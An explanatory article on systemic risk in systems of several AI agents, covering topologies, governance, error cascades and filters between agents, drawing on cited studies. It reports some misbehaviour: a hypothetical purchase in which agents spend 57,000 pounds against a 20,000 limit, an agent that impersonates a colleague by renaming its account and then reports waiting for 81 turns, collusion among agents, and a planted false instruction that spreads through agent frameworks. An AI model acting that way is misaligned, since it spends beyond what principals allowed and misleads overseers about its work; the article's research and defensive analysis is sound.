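# Systemic risk in systems built from several general-purpose AI agents

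## Agents combined into one system, and what systemic risk means

Systemic risk is the risk that a local fault spreads through the links between a system's parts and causes the whole system, or others that depend on it, to fail. Economists use the term for banks and markets. Researchers now also apply it to artificial intelligence (AI) agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision. Companies have begun to combine several agents into one system, in which one agent plans a job, others do parts of it, and the customer or supplier sees a single result. Such a system can fail even when each agent did acceptable work. It can then be hard to establish which agent caused the failure and who should answer for it.

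### Agents and the links between them

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop of planning a step, acting through software tools and observing the result. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, converts that text into actions, such as running a search or sending a payment, and returns the results to the model as new input. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study that the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use this loop to distinguish agents from simpler applications of language models. A pipeline that reads and files invoices runs the same steps every time, whereas an agent booking a hotel can look for another or try different dates if the first one is full.

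Two agents are linked if one can affect what the other does or knows. The link may be a message in plain English, a structured call between programs, or a file that both can read and change. Each running copy of a design is a separate agent, because it has its own context (the text available to the model) and takes its own actions. Two or more agents form a composite system when their combined work reaches the world as the output of one system.

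The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. A handoff occurs when one agent's output becomes another agent's input or instruction. A delegation chain is the sequence of handoffs through which a principal's instruction reaches the agent that acts on it. The system's topology is the pattern of which agents can send messages to which others.

### Four ways of combining agents

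There is no standard list of topologies, the ways agents can be arranged in a system. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes three patterns. *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes five. Four basic arrangements can be distinguished by the path that work takes between agents, and most real products mix them.

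In a chain, each agent finishes its part and passes the result to the next. The insurer Allianz has run something close to this in Australia since July 2025, for claims over food that spoils in a power cut. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes how a claim for 250 Australian dollars passes through seven agents. A planner agent starts the work while a security agent protects the data. Three agents then check in turn that the policy covers spoiled food, that there was bad weather, and that nothing points to fraud. A payout agent calculates the sum and reports it to the planner, so the system is not a pure chain. Finally, an audit agent summarises all the decisions for a human employee, who decides whether to pay. The system was still running in 2026, when Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reported that claims under 500 dollars took less than a day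 to process, down from around seven days.

An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task and assigns the parts to other agents, called subagents. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has been able to run large jobs this way since late May 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*, the model writes a script that starts tens to hundreds of subagents in parallel. Some attempt the work, others try to refute their findings, and the user receives one answer. The programmer Jarred Sumner used the feature to translate Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language into another. Hundreds of agents wrote about 750,000 lines in eleven days, and the new version passed 99.8% of the existing tests, though it was not yet in production when Anthropic described it. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) also recommends the method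 for work other than programming.

Peers in discussion all work on the same question and respond to one another. SpaceXSI, which makes the Grok models, offers a version of Grok 4.20, still in beta in late November 2026, that starts either 4 or 16 agents on a query. SpaceXSI's *Multi Agent* explains that a leader agent combines the discussion and writes the answer. By default, the user sees the leader's answer and tool calls, but not what the other agents wrote.

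Agents can also work together without exchanging messages. In an early 2026 experiment described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini set 16 Claude agents to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. There was no orchestrator. Each agent claimed a task by saving a small text file in a shared folder, did the work, merged it with the other agents' work and deleted the file. In two weeks, at a cost of just under 20,000 dollars, the agents produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build a working Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The arrangement failed for a while when the work could no longer be easily split into separate tasks. Every agent hit the same bug in the kernel build, fixed it and overwrote the other agents' fixes.

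Carlini calls this a very early research prototype. In companies, agents that share only files mostly come together by accident. A 2026 study by Reid and colleagues, which drew on consultations with insurers, online marketplaces, financial firms and start-ups, describes productivity agents that work for different employees and can run into each other in the same documents, calendars and codebases, although nobody designed them as a system. Deliberate combinations were still rare outside programming in mid-2026, and Reid and colleagues had not yet seen a firm connect agents across several business functions on purpose. Their study covers a selection of firms at one point in a fast-moving market. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026), Anthropic's researchers expected interactions between agents to increase very soon.

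### What "general-purpose" adds

Networked computers have traded shares and balanced power grids for decades. Engineers decide in advance what format the data in those systems takes, which programs communicate with each other, and what each program is for. With general-purpose agents, much of this is not decided until the system runs.

Agents can hand work to one another in ordinary sentences, which can leave out details the next agent needs. Reid and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney and two nights near a conference venue. The chatbot passes on an accurate summary, but it doesn't include a departure city. The booking agent assumes, as usual, that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. A form with the departure airport left blank would have halted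 the booking.

An agent can also choose its partners as it works. In Anthropic's Claude Code, each subagent has its own instructions, tools and permissions, along with a description of what it is good for, and the main agent delegates tasks that match the description. The 2025 report by Reid and colleagues describes a network of agents with ongoing jobs, in personnel or finance for example, that must find and negotiate with agents they did not know when they started. Some of what an agent finds on the open internet will have been made by agents. The 2026 study cites research from the UK's AI Security Institute on publicly available tools for agents, in which signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

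Conventional risk assessment starts from a full list of what a system will do, and nobody can write that list for an agent whose job is to do whatever an employee asks. Reid and colleagues report that many such systems never get past the experimental stage as a result, because assessors will not approve them. The usual solution is to limit the agent's tasks until an ordinary assessment can cover them. Allianz's system, for example, handles only one kind of small claim.

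### Systemic risk, from banks to agents

Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) explain in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* that in finance, systemic risk means the possible collapse of an entire financial system or market. A bank that fails cannot repay the other banks that lent to it. Those banks then run short themselves, and depositors at sound banks get scared and withdraw their money. A regulator who examines each bank separately can find them all healthy and still miss the danger, which lies in what the banks owe each other.

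Darius and colleagues carry the idea over to interacting agents and set the bar high: the event must seriously impair a system or a large part of it, or threaten serious damage to society's values or assets. Their first example is a mistake in an AI-driven electricity grid that blacks out a country. The same route from local fault to general failure exists on a smaller scale, though, inside a single company's composite system or between that system and the suppliers it pays. What makes the risk systemic in this wider sense is the part that the links play, whatever the size of the loss. (European Union law gives the phrase a meaning of its own, which belongs with legal liability.)

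The sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, names two conditions that together make a system's own structure produce accidents. The first is complex interaction, in which parts of the system affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot readily see. The second is tight coupling, in which steps follow one another quickly and with little slack, so a fault reaches the next part before anyone can step in. A dam is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in simple and visible ways. A university has many unexpected interactions, but there is nearly always time to postpone something or work around it. A nuclear plant meets both conditions. Perrow argued that in such a system, small faults will sooner or later combine into an accident that no one foresaw. He called these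 accidents "normal" because they result from the system's design, though they may be rare.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues disputed how much follows from this. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which look complex and tightly coupled, and found very few serious accidents. They credited training, redundancy and a culture in which junior staff can stop an operation. Perrow also placed industries on the two scales by judgement rather than measurement. The conditions are therefore more useful for questioning a design than for forecasting accidents.

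In composite systems, free-form handoffs and partners chosen at run time allow interactions that nobody planned. These systems can also be tightly coupled. Reid and colleagues point out that agents work at machine speed, so a failure can spread through a system faster than a person can intervene. The Allianz employee who decides each payment provides slack in Perrow's sense. Without that employee, money would leave the company within minutes of a claim, based on whatever the seven agents had passed to one another.

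### Who governs the agents

How much anyone can do about such a failure depends on who controls the agents. The 2026 study groups deployments by the minimum governance that every pair of agents shares.

Under *singular governance*, one organisation sets every agent's goals and permissions and can change or stop any of them. For example, ServiceNow, a business software company, sells an orchestrator that coordinates specialised agents across a customer's departments. Renting an agent from a vendor does not by itself end singular governance, because Reid and colleagues treat the customer and the vendor as jointly deploying one agent.

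Under *federated governance*, several organisations govern their own agents and follow shared rules that they agreed among themselves or accepted from a platform. The paper compares this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and is routine because both work within one international framework. Walmart already uses agents from the firm Pactum to negotiate with suppliers within set limits. The suppliers still use human negotiators, so the arrangement will be fully federated only when they use their own agents.

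In *open environments*, nobody governs the whole system. OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in January 2026, can check its user in for a flight or deal with a company's customer-service system on the open web, where there is no list of acceptable counterparts. An organisation that sends an agent there can restrict its own agent but must assume that any other could be hostile. A company can also enter an open environment without noticing. If a customer uses an agent to talk to the company's service agent, the system now contains an agent that the company does not govern.

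The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* summarises a 2025 taxonomy of failures by Lewis Hammond and colleagues. It distinguishes miscoordination between agents that share a goal, conflict between agents whose goals differ, and collusion, where agents cooperate in ways they should not, for instance in a market. Miscoordination can occur among a single organisation's own agents, while conflict and collusion become much more likely once the agents serve principals with different interests.

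### The laboratory purchase

A research laboratory needs reagents, the chemicals that its experiments use up, for three current projects. It leaves the purchase to agents. It instructs an orchestrator from vendor A to buy reagents for all three projects and spend at most 20,000 pounds in total.

The orchestrator divides the job by project and assigns the parts to three buying agents from vendor B. Each agent receives its project's needs and a spending limit of "at most 20,000". Each then compares suppliers and places an order costing 19,000 pounds.

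The orders go to a payment agent from vendor C. The agent checks each of the three orders separately against the 20,000-pound limit, finds it below the limit, and pays. The laboratory has now spent 57,000 pounds, and no person has looked at any of the orders.

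## How errors grow along a chain of agents

In the laboratory purchase, the spending limit stopped working when the orchestrator gave it in full to three agents. A more ordinary failure starts with a simple mistake. Suppose a buying agent misreads a pack size and orders a tenth of the reagent a project needs. The payment agent pays, a scheduling agent books the experiment for the delivery date, and a reporting agent tells the project's funder when to expect results. Each later agent did its part correctly, given what it had received. An error that later agents accept as true and build on is called an error cascade.

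### The product rule

Longer chains fail more often because every step is another chance to go wrong. If each step independently succeeds with probability p and one error anywhere spoils the result, a chain of n steps succeeds with probability p^n. When p is 0.95, a chain of 20 steps succeeds only 36% of the time. For the whole chain to succeed 95% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.7% of the time, or fail roughly once in 390 steps instead of once in 20. The arithmetic is the same whether a step is a single action or an agent's whole contribution.

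If a check after each step catches and corrects a share c of the errors, an error gets through only when the step fails and the check misses it, which happens with probability (1 − p)(1 − c). If c is 0.8, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and the 20-step chain succeeds 82% of the time.

By this arithmetic, a single check at the end that caught and repaired 80% of the spoiled results would do slightly better, at 87%, than checking early. The case for early checks depends on whether errors become harder to catch as they move along the chain.

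### When the assumptions fail

The product rule assumes that errors are independent, that any error makes the whole chain fail, and that no later step corrects an error. Relaxing any of these assumptions changes the forecast for the 20-step chain.

Errors are often not independent, because some jobs are harder than others. Suppose a chain has 20 steps, and that every step succeeds in the easy half of jobs, while each step has a 90% chance of succeeding in the hard half. The average step still succeeds 95% of the time, but 56% of chains succeed, compared with 36% if errors were independent. All the failures occur in the hard jobs, of which only 12% succeed. Errors can also become more frequent as a run goes on, in which case estimates based on short jobs will be too high for long ones.

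Many errors are harmless. If half of them make no difference to the result, only 2.5% of steps do damage and the chain succeeds 60% of the time.

Under the product rule, the success rate falls towards zero as the chain grows, but it can level off if later steps repair earlier errors. Suppose that each step still introduces an error 5% of the time, but that once the work contains an error, each step has a 20% chance of correcting it. The success rate then settles at 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05), or 80%, where new errors and repairs balance.

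The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) points out that real agents do sometimes better and sometimes worse than the product rule predicts. Mittal's *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested nine models on four artificial tasks of increasing length. In 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task, a curve of the form p^n fitted the results better than a straight line or a sudden drop did. In one task, the agent had to follow a chain of links, each revealing only the next. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded every time with two or four links, 67% of the time with eight, and 27% with sixteen. Under the product rule, its success rate with sixteen links should have been 67% squared, or 45%.

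Mittal also found that accuracy per step fell during long runs, from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, and that agents rarely recovered from an error. The models were small or old by the standards of late 2026. The paper's projections to longer jobs are also unsound. A 61% success rate per step implies about 2% over eight steps, but Mittal gives 42%.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) covers 23,392 runs by ten models. One of them, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 76% of short tasks and 22% of tasks four times as long. If errors were independent and occurred at a constant rate, it would have succeeded on 33% of the longer tasks. The ten models' average fell less than the same calculation predicts, from 76% to 51% rather than to about 34%, and the three strongest still succeeded at least 79% of the time on the longest tasks. The paper attributes the steep declines to errors clustering within a run. But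 clustering alone would make success on long tasks more common than predicted, because it concentrates errors in fewer runs, so the error rate probably also rose with length.

How soon agents fail also depends on the kind of work. According to *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), agents that move through a physical or simulated space can fail after a few actions, while agents that browse the web can keep working over a similar number. A value of p from one kind of work is therefore a poor guide to its value in another.

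### How an error changes form

The product rule treats an error as unchanging along the chain. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Singh and Pawar (2026) tested what happens to a false number when agents keep reworking it.

Singh and Pawar's chain has four agents: a researcher that extracts figures from a company's filings, an analyst that computes changes and ratios, a writer that turns these into a report, and a reviewer that checks the report for consistency. Each later agent sees only the text from the one before it. Singh and Pawar planted 346 errors in the researcher's answers to 140 questions, mostly by shifting dollar amounts by 15–40%. In their example, Boeing's cost of sales becomes 71.2 billion dollars instead of 63.1 billion. The analyst computes an 8.3% increase from the false figure, and the writer attributes the increase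 to supply chain disruptions. The reviewer has no filings to compare the report with, and approves it.

Singh and Pawar describe an error as passing through four states: raw fact, derived figure, narrative and invisible. They ran two experiments on how hard an error is to catch in each state. In one, OpenAI's GPT-4o checked each agent's output for suspicious claims without seeing the filings. In the other, an automatic gate at each handoff compared the numbers with reference values.

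| State of the error | Agent that wrote the text | Errors GPT-4o detected | Errors that escaped the next gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw fact | Researcher | 72.0% | 24.6% |
| Derived figure | Analyst | 60.4% | 48.3% |
| Narrative | Writer | 53.2% | 89.3% |
| Invisible | Reviewer | 50.9% | no further gate |

GPT-4o's error detection rate fell most when the analyst agent turned facts into calculations, and hardly at all when the reviewer agent approved the report. A stronger detector helps, but even the best of five models, Qwen3.5-397B, found only 87% of the errors in their raw form. Errors in dollar amounts were harder to catch than errors in percentages, because a cost that is wrong by an eighth is still believable for Boeing. A model can't find that kind of error without checking the source.

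With gates at all three handoffs, 16.2% of the errors survived into the final report, compared with 60.7% without any check and 58.4% with a single check at the end. This comparison cannot establish Singh and Pawar's conclusion that when a system checks matters more than whether it checks at all, because no agent came after the final check to correct the errors it flagged. The gates also had the right numbers to compare with, which many real systems would lack. Even then, in about a third of the cases that a gate caught, the next agent dropped the false number without replacing it with the right one.

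The three escape probabilities also can't be reliably multiplied together, because errors that slipped past one gate, such as numbers in an unexpected format, tended to slip past the next. Their product implies that 10.6% of errors survive, fairly close to the 16.2% that Singh and Pawar measured. But the first gate caught 75.4% of the errors and all three together caught only 76.9%, whereas independent gates would have caught 89%.

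The paper's confidence intervals suggest that it divides the number of errors each gate caught by all 346 errors. Only about a quarter of the errors were still in the text when the third gate ran, so its 89.3% miss rate seems to include many that were already gone. If so, the third gate missed a little over half of the errors that reached it. GPT-4o's results also suggest that errors become harder to see, though some had probably dropped out of the text there too. The best-supported advice is to compare raw figures with their source before calculating with them.

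### When later agents reduce errors

Later agents can also remove errors, particularly if they see more than the previous agent's text. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, June 2026) reports 500 experiments, half with chains of two agents and half with chains of three. The agents wrote about ten topics, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire, and each received the original question and all the earlier answers. An automatic score from 0 to 1 measured how far the claims in each answer lacked factual support.

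The score, where lower is better, improved from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last in the three-agent chains, and from 0.413 to 0.345 in the two-agent chains. Jamshidi and colleagues also followed individual claims from one agent to the next. The later agent corrected 35% of them, weakened 19%, left 21% as false as before, made 7% worse, and deleted 11%. Some of the material lost was true, and factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 over the three-agent chains.

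Much of the improvement could come from differences between the models, because in the 500 runs GPT-5.3 always went first and had the worst score, while Llama 3 70B always came last in the chains of three and had the best. A separate test that varied the order suggests that position also matters. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.418 when it answered first, but 0.326 or 0.338 when it answered last. The later agent's access to the original question may explain why these chains reduced errors while Singh and Pawar's hid them, but no experiment has compared the two designs directly.

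A mistake in the first step can affect every later step. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) gave 673 multiple-choice questions to chains of three agents. A planner proposed an answer, an executor answered the question after seeing the proposal, and a critic reviewed the result. Barrak assigned GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to the roles in eight combinations and recorded whether the answer was right after each stage.

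The executor or critic corrected a wrong answer on 1.3% to 10.0% of questions, depending on the model and the role, and made a right answer wrong on 0.25% to 1.9%. Planners' error rates varied far more, from under 1% for Gemini on programming questions to 40% for GPT-4o on school and university entrance exams. Barrak concluded that a flawed first plan was the best predictor of failure.

Part of this conclusion comes from the method. When all three agents answered wrongly, Barrak's rule attributed the error to the planner, although each agent might have got a hard question wrong on its own. The exam results also show how well later agents can correct earlier errors. When Claude and Gemini followed GPT-4o, only 9% of the final answers were wrong, compared with 23% when GPT-4o filled all three roles. Claude and Gemini made up for a weak planner, but the chain did no better than its strongest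 member, Gemini, which got 8% wrong on its own. Errors on multiple-choice questions are also easier to correct than errors in most real work, because the critic can just pick another letter.

### What summaries leave out

An agent that summarizes other agents' work can omit true findings as well as pass on false ones, and an omitted finding may be the one that would have exposed an error. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) studies how many of the facts that subagents discover reach the agent that writes the final answer, and calls this number the yield.

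Suppose an agent receives b items and keeps each one with probability r(b). Its summary contains b × r(b) items on average. If every agent in a tree of k levels receives b items, there are N = b^k findings at the bottom. Each must be kept in k summaries to reach the top, so the average number that reach the top is (b × r(b))^k.

The threshold is b × r(b) = 1, where each summary keeps one finding on average, however many came in, and an average of one finding reaches the top of a tree of any shape or size. Above the threshold, larger trees yield more findings, while below it the yield moves closer to zero with every added level. A plain chain has b = 1, so its yield is r(1)^k. This is the product rule again, with the survival of a finding in place of the success of a step.

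Agents tend to drop more items when they have more to read. He represents this with r(b) = C × b^(−δ), where C is the chance that an item survives a summary when it is the only item, and δ sets how fast that chance falls as items are added. Substituting this into the formula gives a yield of C^k × N^(1−δ). The number of levels, k, appears only in C^k, and C cannot be greater than 1, so adding levels never raises the yield. In a deeper tree, each agent reads less and loses less per summary, but each item passes through more summaries, so the total loss from crowding is the same.

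From 600 runs of a research agent, He estimated δ at 0.34 and C at 0.57. With those values, one agent that handles 100 findings keeps about 12. An orchestrator with ten subagents, each covering ten findings, ends up with about 7. Using records from other multi-agent systems, He also estimated that about one instruction in sixteen leads an agent off target, which lowers the orchestrator's total to about 6.

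These loss estimates may be too high. He measured C from web searches that returned a single result, and counted a result as lost if the agent did not mention it in its next turn, even if the page was irrelevant and the agent was right to ignore it. A subagent's report also differs from a search result, and an orchestrator could keep a much larger share of it.

In He's model, an extra level protects the orchestrator from false information. If each item has a 2% chance of being false, an agent that reads 100 findings has a 13% chance (0.98^100) of seeing no errors, while an orchestrator that reads ten summaries has an 82% chance (0.98^10). But this calculation uses the same 2% chance for a summary of ten findings as for a single finding. In Singh and Pawar's chain, false numbers became hard to see in the summaries.

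Splitting the work also saves money on large jobs, because a single agent must keep rereading a growing record of its work. By He's calculation, two levels of agents deliver more than one level for the same cost once a job involves more than 403 findings. Most jobs in He's data were much smaller, with the median session using 22 tool results in Claude Code and 40 in OpenAI's programming agent, Codex.

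### Better models and repair

All these forecasts depend on p, and p is rising. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest measurements from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months, and had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026. An agent with a 5% chance of a fatal error at each step would almost never finish a job that long, so the newest models must make far fewer such errors, repair more of them, or both.

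A 50% success rate is a low standard for a system that sends payments. If fatal errors occur at a constant rate, a model with a 50% time horizon of 27 hours has an 80% horizon of about 9 hours and a 99% horizon of 23 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports 50% and 80% horizons but not 99% horizons, because measuring those would take many more tasks, all of them very short. METR expects a similar trend at 99%.

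AI progress is fastest where a computer can check the result. Reid and colleagues call software the exception among agents' uses because errors there surface quickly. In law, a qualified person has to judge the work, and in long-range planning there may be no right answer to check against, so early errors compound over later steps. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

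There is less evidence that agents repair their own errors. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced the origin of the error in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The error typically entered 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence in the record, such as a search result or another agent's message, contradicted the error before the failure. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on that evidence. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 31% of all 95 runs, but no response removed the error.

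An agent can overlook information available to it. In one example, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was stored. It was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to someone else and spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

These runs come from public collections from 2025, and Claude annotated them. Because Wang and colleagues looked only at failures, they could not count the runs in which agents noticed an error and fixed it. Their results therefore cannot show how often the newest models fix their mistakes. The gains in time horizon suggest that models have become better at this.

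In most of the study's runs, a separate judge that read the ignored evidence would have had enough information to spot the mistake, provided it did not share the other agents' blind spots. Restoring the agents to their state just before the error is a weaker remedy. It would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs, but in 56 others the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again.

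## How the links between agents spread or contain a failure

In a one-way chain, each agent can pass an error only to the next agent. When several agents read the same message, an error in it can spread to all of them at once. How far the error spreads depends on which agents read which messages and how readily they accept what they read.

### A threshold for spreading

Suppose k agents read a false message and each accepts it with probability a. Every agent that accepts it repeats it to k new readers. Each false message then leads to k × a new ones on average. The error tends to die out if k × a is below 1 and to spread if it is above 1.

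With four readers and a 20% chance of acceptance, k × a is 0.8. On average, 0.8 agents accept the message in the first round, 0.64 in the second, and four in total before it disappears. If the chance of acceptance rises to 30%, k × a is 1.2. In the tenth round, about six more agents accept the message on average, and the number is still growing. Even above the threshold, about 60% of false messages in this example die out because early readers happen to reject them.

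The rule assumes that each agent receiving the message hasn't seen it before, but in a system of five or ten agents, the message soon comes back to agents that have. Agents may also repeat a claim for several rounds, or drop it when something contradicts it.

### An infection model for agents

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, allow for both effects with a model from epidemiology. Let s_i(t) be the probability that agent i relies on a particular false claim in round t. In the next round, this probability becomes

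s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) × s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × [1 − ∏(1 − β × s_j(t))]

The first part covers an agent that already relies on the claim and drops it with probability δ. The second covers an agent that does not yet rely on it. Each agent j whose messages this agent reads independently passes the claim on with probability β, and the product ∏ is the probability that none of them does. If β is 0.37 and an agent reads two others that hold the claim, it accepts the claim with probability 1 − 0.63², or about 60%.

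While few agents hold the claim, their number grows if β × ρ is greater than δ. The spectral radius, ρ, measures how much the links multiply a signal that keeps circulating. If five agents all read one another, ρ is 4. If one agent exchanges messages with four others that do not talk among themselves, ρ is 2. In a one-way chain, ρ is 0 because no signal returns to an agent that sent it. An agent holds the claim for about 1/δ rounds, so β × ρ / δ corresponds to k × a in the simpler rule.

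Xie and colleagues estimated β and δ by running groups of five agents for five rounds, 20 times for each topology. They planted a random codeword instead of a false claim and counted the agents whose output contained it.

| Topology | β | δ | ρ | Agents with the codeword at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One central agent and four others | 0.67 | 0.000 | 2 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% |
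| Chain with some links back | 0.85 | 0.020 | varies | 82% |
| All agents read one another | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 98% |

The model's curves follow the measurements closely, but this is weak evidence for the model because two parameters were fitted to only four points per topology. The rest of the equation is also supposed to account for the links, so that β describes only the agents, yet β ranges from 0.37 to 0.92 as the links change.

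The threshold fails for the one-way chain, where ρ is 0. It predicts that the codeword will not spread, but 92% of agents ended up with it. An error can travel down a chain without multiplying if it survives each handoff, as in the product rule. Xie and colleagues call the threshold a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

Xie and colleagues ran a more realistic test of whether agents would rely on a false claim, rather than just repeat a codeword. They added an outdated notice about a change of data source to the first agent's instructions in six popular software frameworks, each running three or four agents. In five frameworks, every agent came to rely on the notice, and in the sixth, 89% did. Most agents in LangGraph, which routes all work through a supervisor, relied on it by the second step, while in frameworks that pass work along a chain it spread one agent at a time. Several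 of the systems included a reviewer, but the notice still spread.

Developers train models to follow instructions, so models accept a false statement unusually readily when it appears in their instructions. When Xie and colleagues instead inserted a plain false claim into an ordinary message, it seldom reached the final output, although in one combination of framework and task it did 47% of the time. The chance of acceptance, a, therefore depends heavily on where the claim appears, and a value measured in one place is a poor guide to the value in another.

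### A filter between agents

Xie and colleagues propose a filter that intercepts every message between agents. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It passes on claims that agree with the record and returns those that contradict it to the sender with the conflicting evidence. The filter either labels the remaining claims as unverified or checks them against outside sources, depending on how strict the user wants it to be.

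The tests used planted falsehoods, many of them worded to look official. The filter's fastest setting kept them out of the final output in 89% of runs and its strictest in 94%, compared with 32% when the agents only reviewed their own messages. Per usable result, the strictest setting used about 4.5 times as much text as self-review and took more than twice as long. When Xie and colleagues let the filter flag claims without blocking them, only 3% of runs stayed clean.

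The filter checked uncertain claims against a knowledge base that the researchers had built, so, like the gates in Singh and Pawar's chain, it had reference facts that many real systems lack. It also seems to slow the spread of errors more than prevent it. In one LangGraph test, the fastest setting cut β from 0.42 to 0.07, and the final share of agents holding the false claim fell from 80% to 18%. But the fitted δ was zero, so even the smaller β was above the threshold, and under the model the claim would have kept spreading in a longer run.

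### Comparing structures at equal cost

An error can also do damage without spreading from agent to agent, if nothing catches it before the system combines the agents' work. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared structures with and without such a check. The latest version covers 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, a set of tasks and one of five architectures:

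- a single agent;
- independent agents, whose answers the system joins together without comparing them;
- a centralised system, in which an orchestrator directs subagents and combines their work;
- a decentralised system, in which all agents debate;
- a hybrid, which adds messages between subagents to the centralised system.

Each architecture had the same tools, prompts and total reasoning budget, about 4,800 tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt, so a system with more agents had fewer tokens for each one. Keeping these equal isolates the effect of the structure, but in practice people often add agents to use more tokens on a task.

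The results ranged from 80.8% better than a single agent to 70.0% worse. The best result came from a centralised system on financial analysis, where the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. One agent could read regulatory news while another studied company filings and a third looked at operations. The worst came from independent agents on planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where the success rate fell from 56.8% to 17.0%. A single agent made a wall there in three steps, by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although only the crafting needed doing, and used its budget on messages.

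Across all tasks, using several agents lowered performance by 0.3% on average. The most reliable pattern was that extra agents helped less when a single agent was already good at the task, and they helped little once it succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones succeed alone at many more tasks, which should leave fewer cases where splitting the work helps at equal cost.

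### What 17.2 and 4.4 measure

Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralised systems by a factor of 4.4. These factors cannot describe how many more tasks the systems failed than a single agent did, because a single agent failed 53.4% of the tasks, and even 4.4 times that is more than 100%.

The figures are "trace-level" factors, which Kim and colleagues estimated by analysing the text in the agents' logs. They define this factor as a measure of the extra computation caused by coordination failures between agents. They also define a task-level factor, which is the system's failure rate divided by a single agent's. The comparison below is based on their average success rates.

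| Architecture | Trace-level factor | Tasks failed | Task-level factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 53.4% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 63.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 52.3% | 0.98 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 53.7% | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 54.8% | 1.03 |

Independent agents thus failed 18% more tasks than a single agent, and centralised systems failed about 1% more. Kim and colleagues report task-level factors of roughly 1.1 to 1.3, which do not match these averages.

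The trace-level definition also fits the independent agents badly. They exchange no messages, and Kim and colleagues recorded no coordination failures among them, yet they have by far the highest factor, 17.2. Elsewhere the paper attributes this figure to individual mistakes that go straight into the final output because nothing checks them. Such mistakes are not extra work, and they do not involve one agent misleading another. In the paper's statistical model, the trace-level factor on its own did not help predict success once the model accounted for other features.

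Other figures in the study give better evidence that an orchestrator catches errors. Agents in centralised systems left out facts they had already established in 8.3% of cases, compared with 24.1% for independent agents, and contradicted themselves in 9.1% of cases, compared with 16.8%. On average, catching these errors only made up for the performance lost by dividing the work, since the centralised systems completed about as many tasks as a single agent.

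### When a hub checks and when it spreads

An orchestrator is usually also a hub, an agent that the other agents' messages pass through. Kim and colleagues found that errors did less damage in systems with a hub, but in Xie and colleagues' tests a hub spread errors to every agent almost at once. The two results are consistent once we account for where the error starts.

Xie and colleagues tested this in two hub systems. The infection rate was 100% in both when they planted the error in the hub, but 9.7% and 15.9% when they planted it in another agent, because the error could then spread only if the hub accepted it. Kim and colleagues' orchestrators were like the hubs in the second case, since they read the work of subagents that had made mistakes.

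Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, found a similar advantage when they made some agents produce mistakes. Performance fell by 5.5% when one agent directed two others that also talked to each other, and by 10.5% and 23.7% in two structures without this hierarchy. Adding an agent to inspect messages, or letting every agent challenge the others, recovered up to 96.4% of the errors.

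But a hub cannot check a report if it has nothing to compare it with. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) damaged, delayed or deleted messages between agents in an experiment of more than 29,000 runs. In their hub system, a supervisor gave a task to one worker and then judged the evidence the worker sent back. The hub system succeeded in 3.2% of the runs with a fault, no better than a chain (3.3%). A third system, which also sent the worker's evidence directly to the final decision-maker, succeeded in 53.0%.

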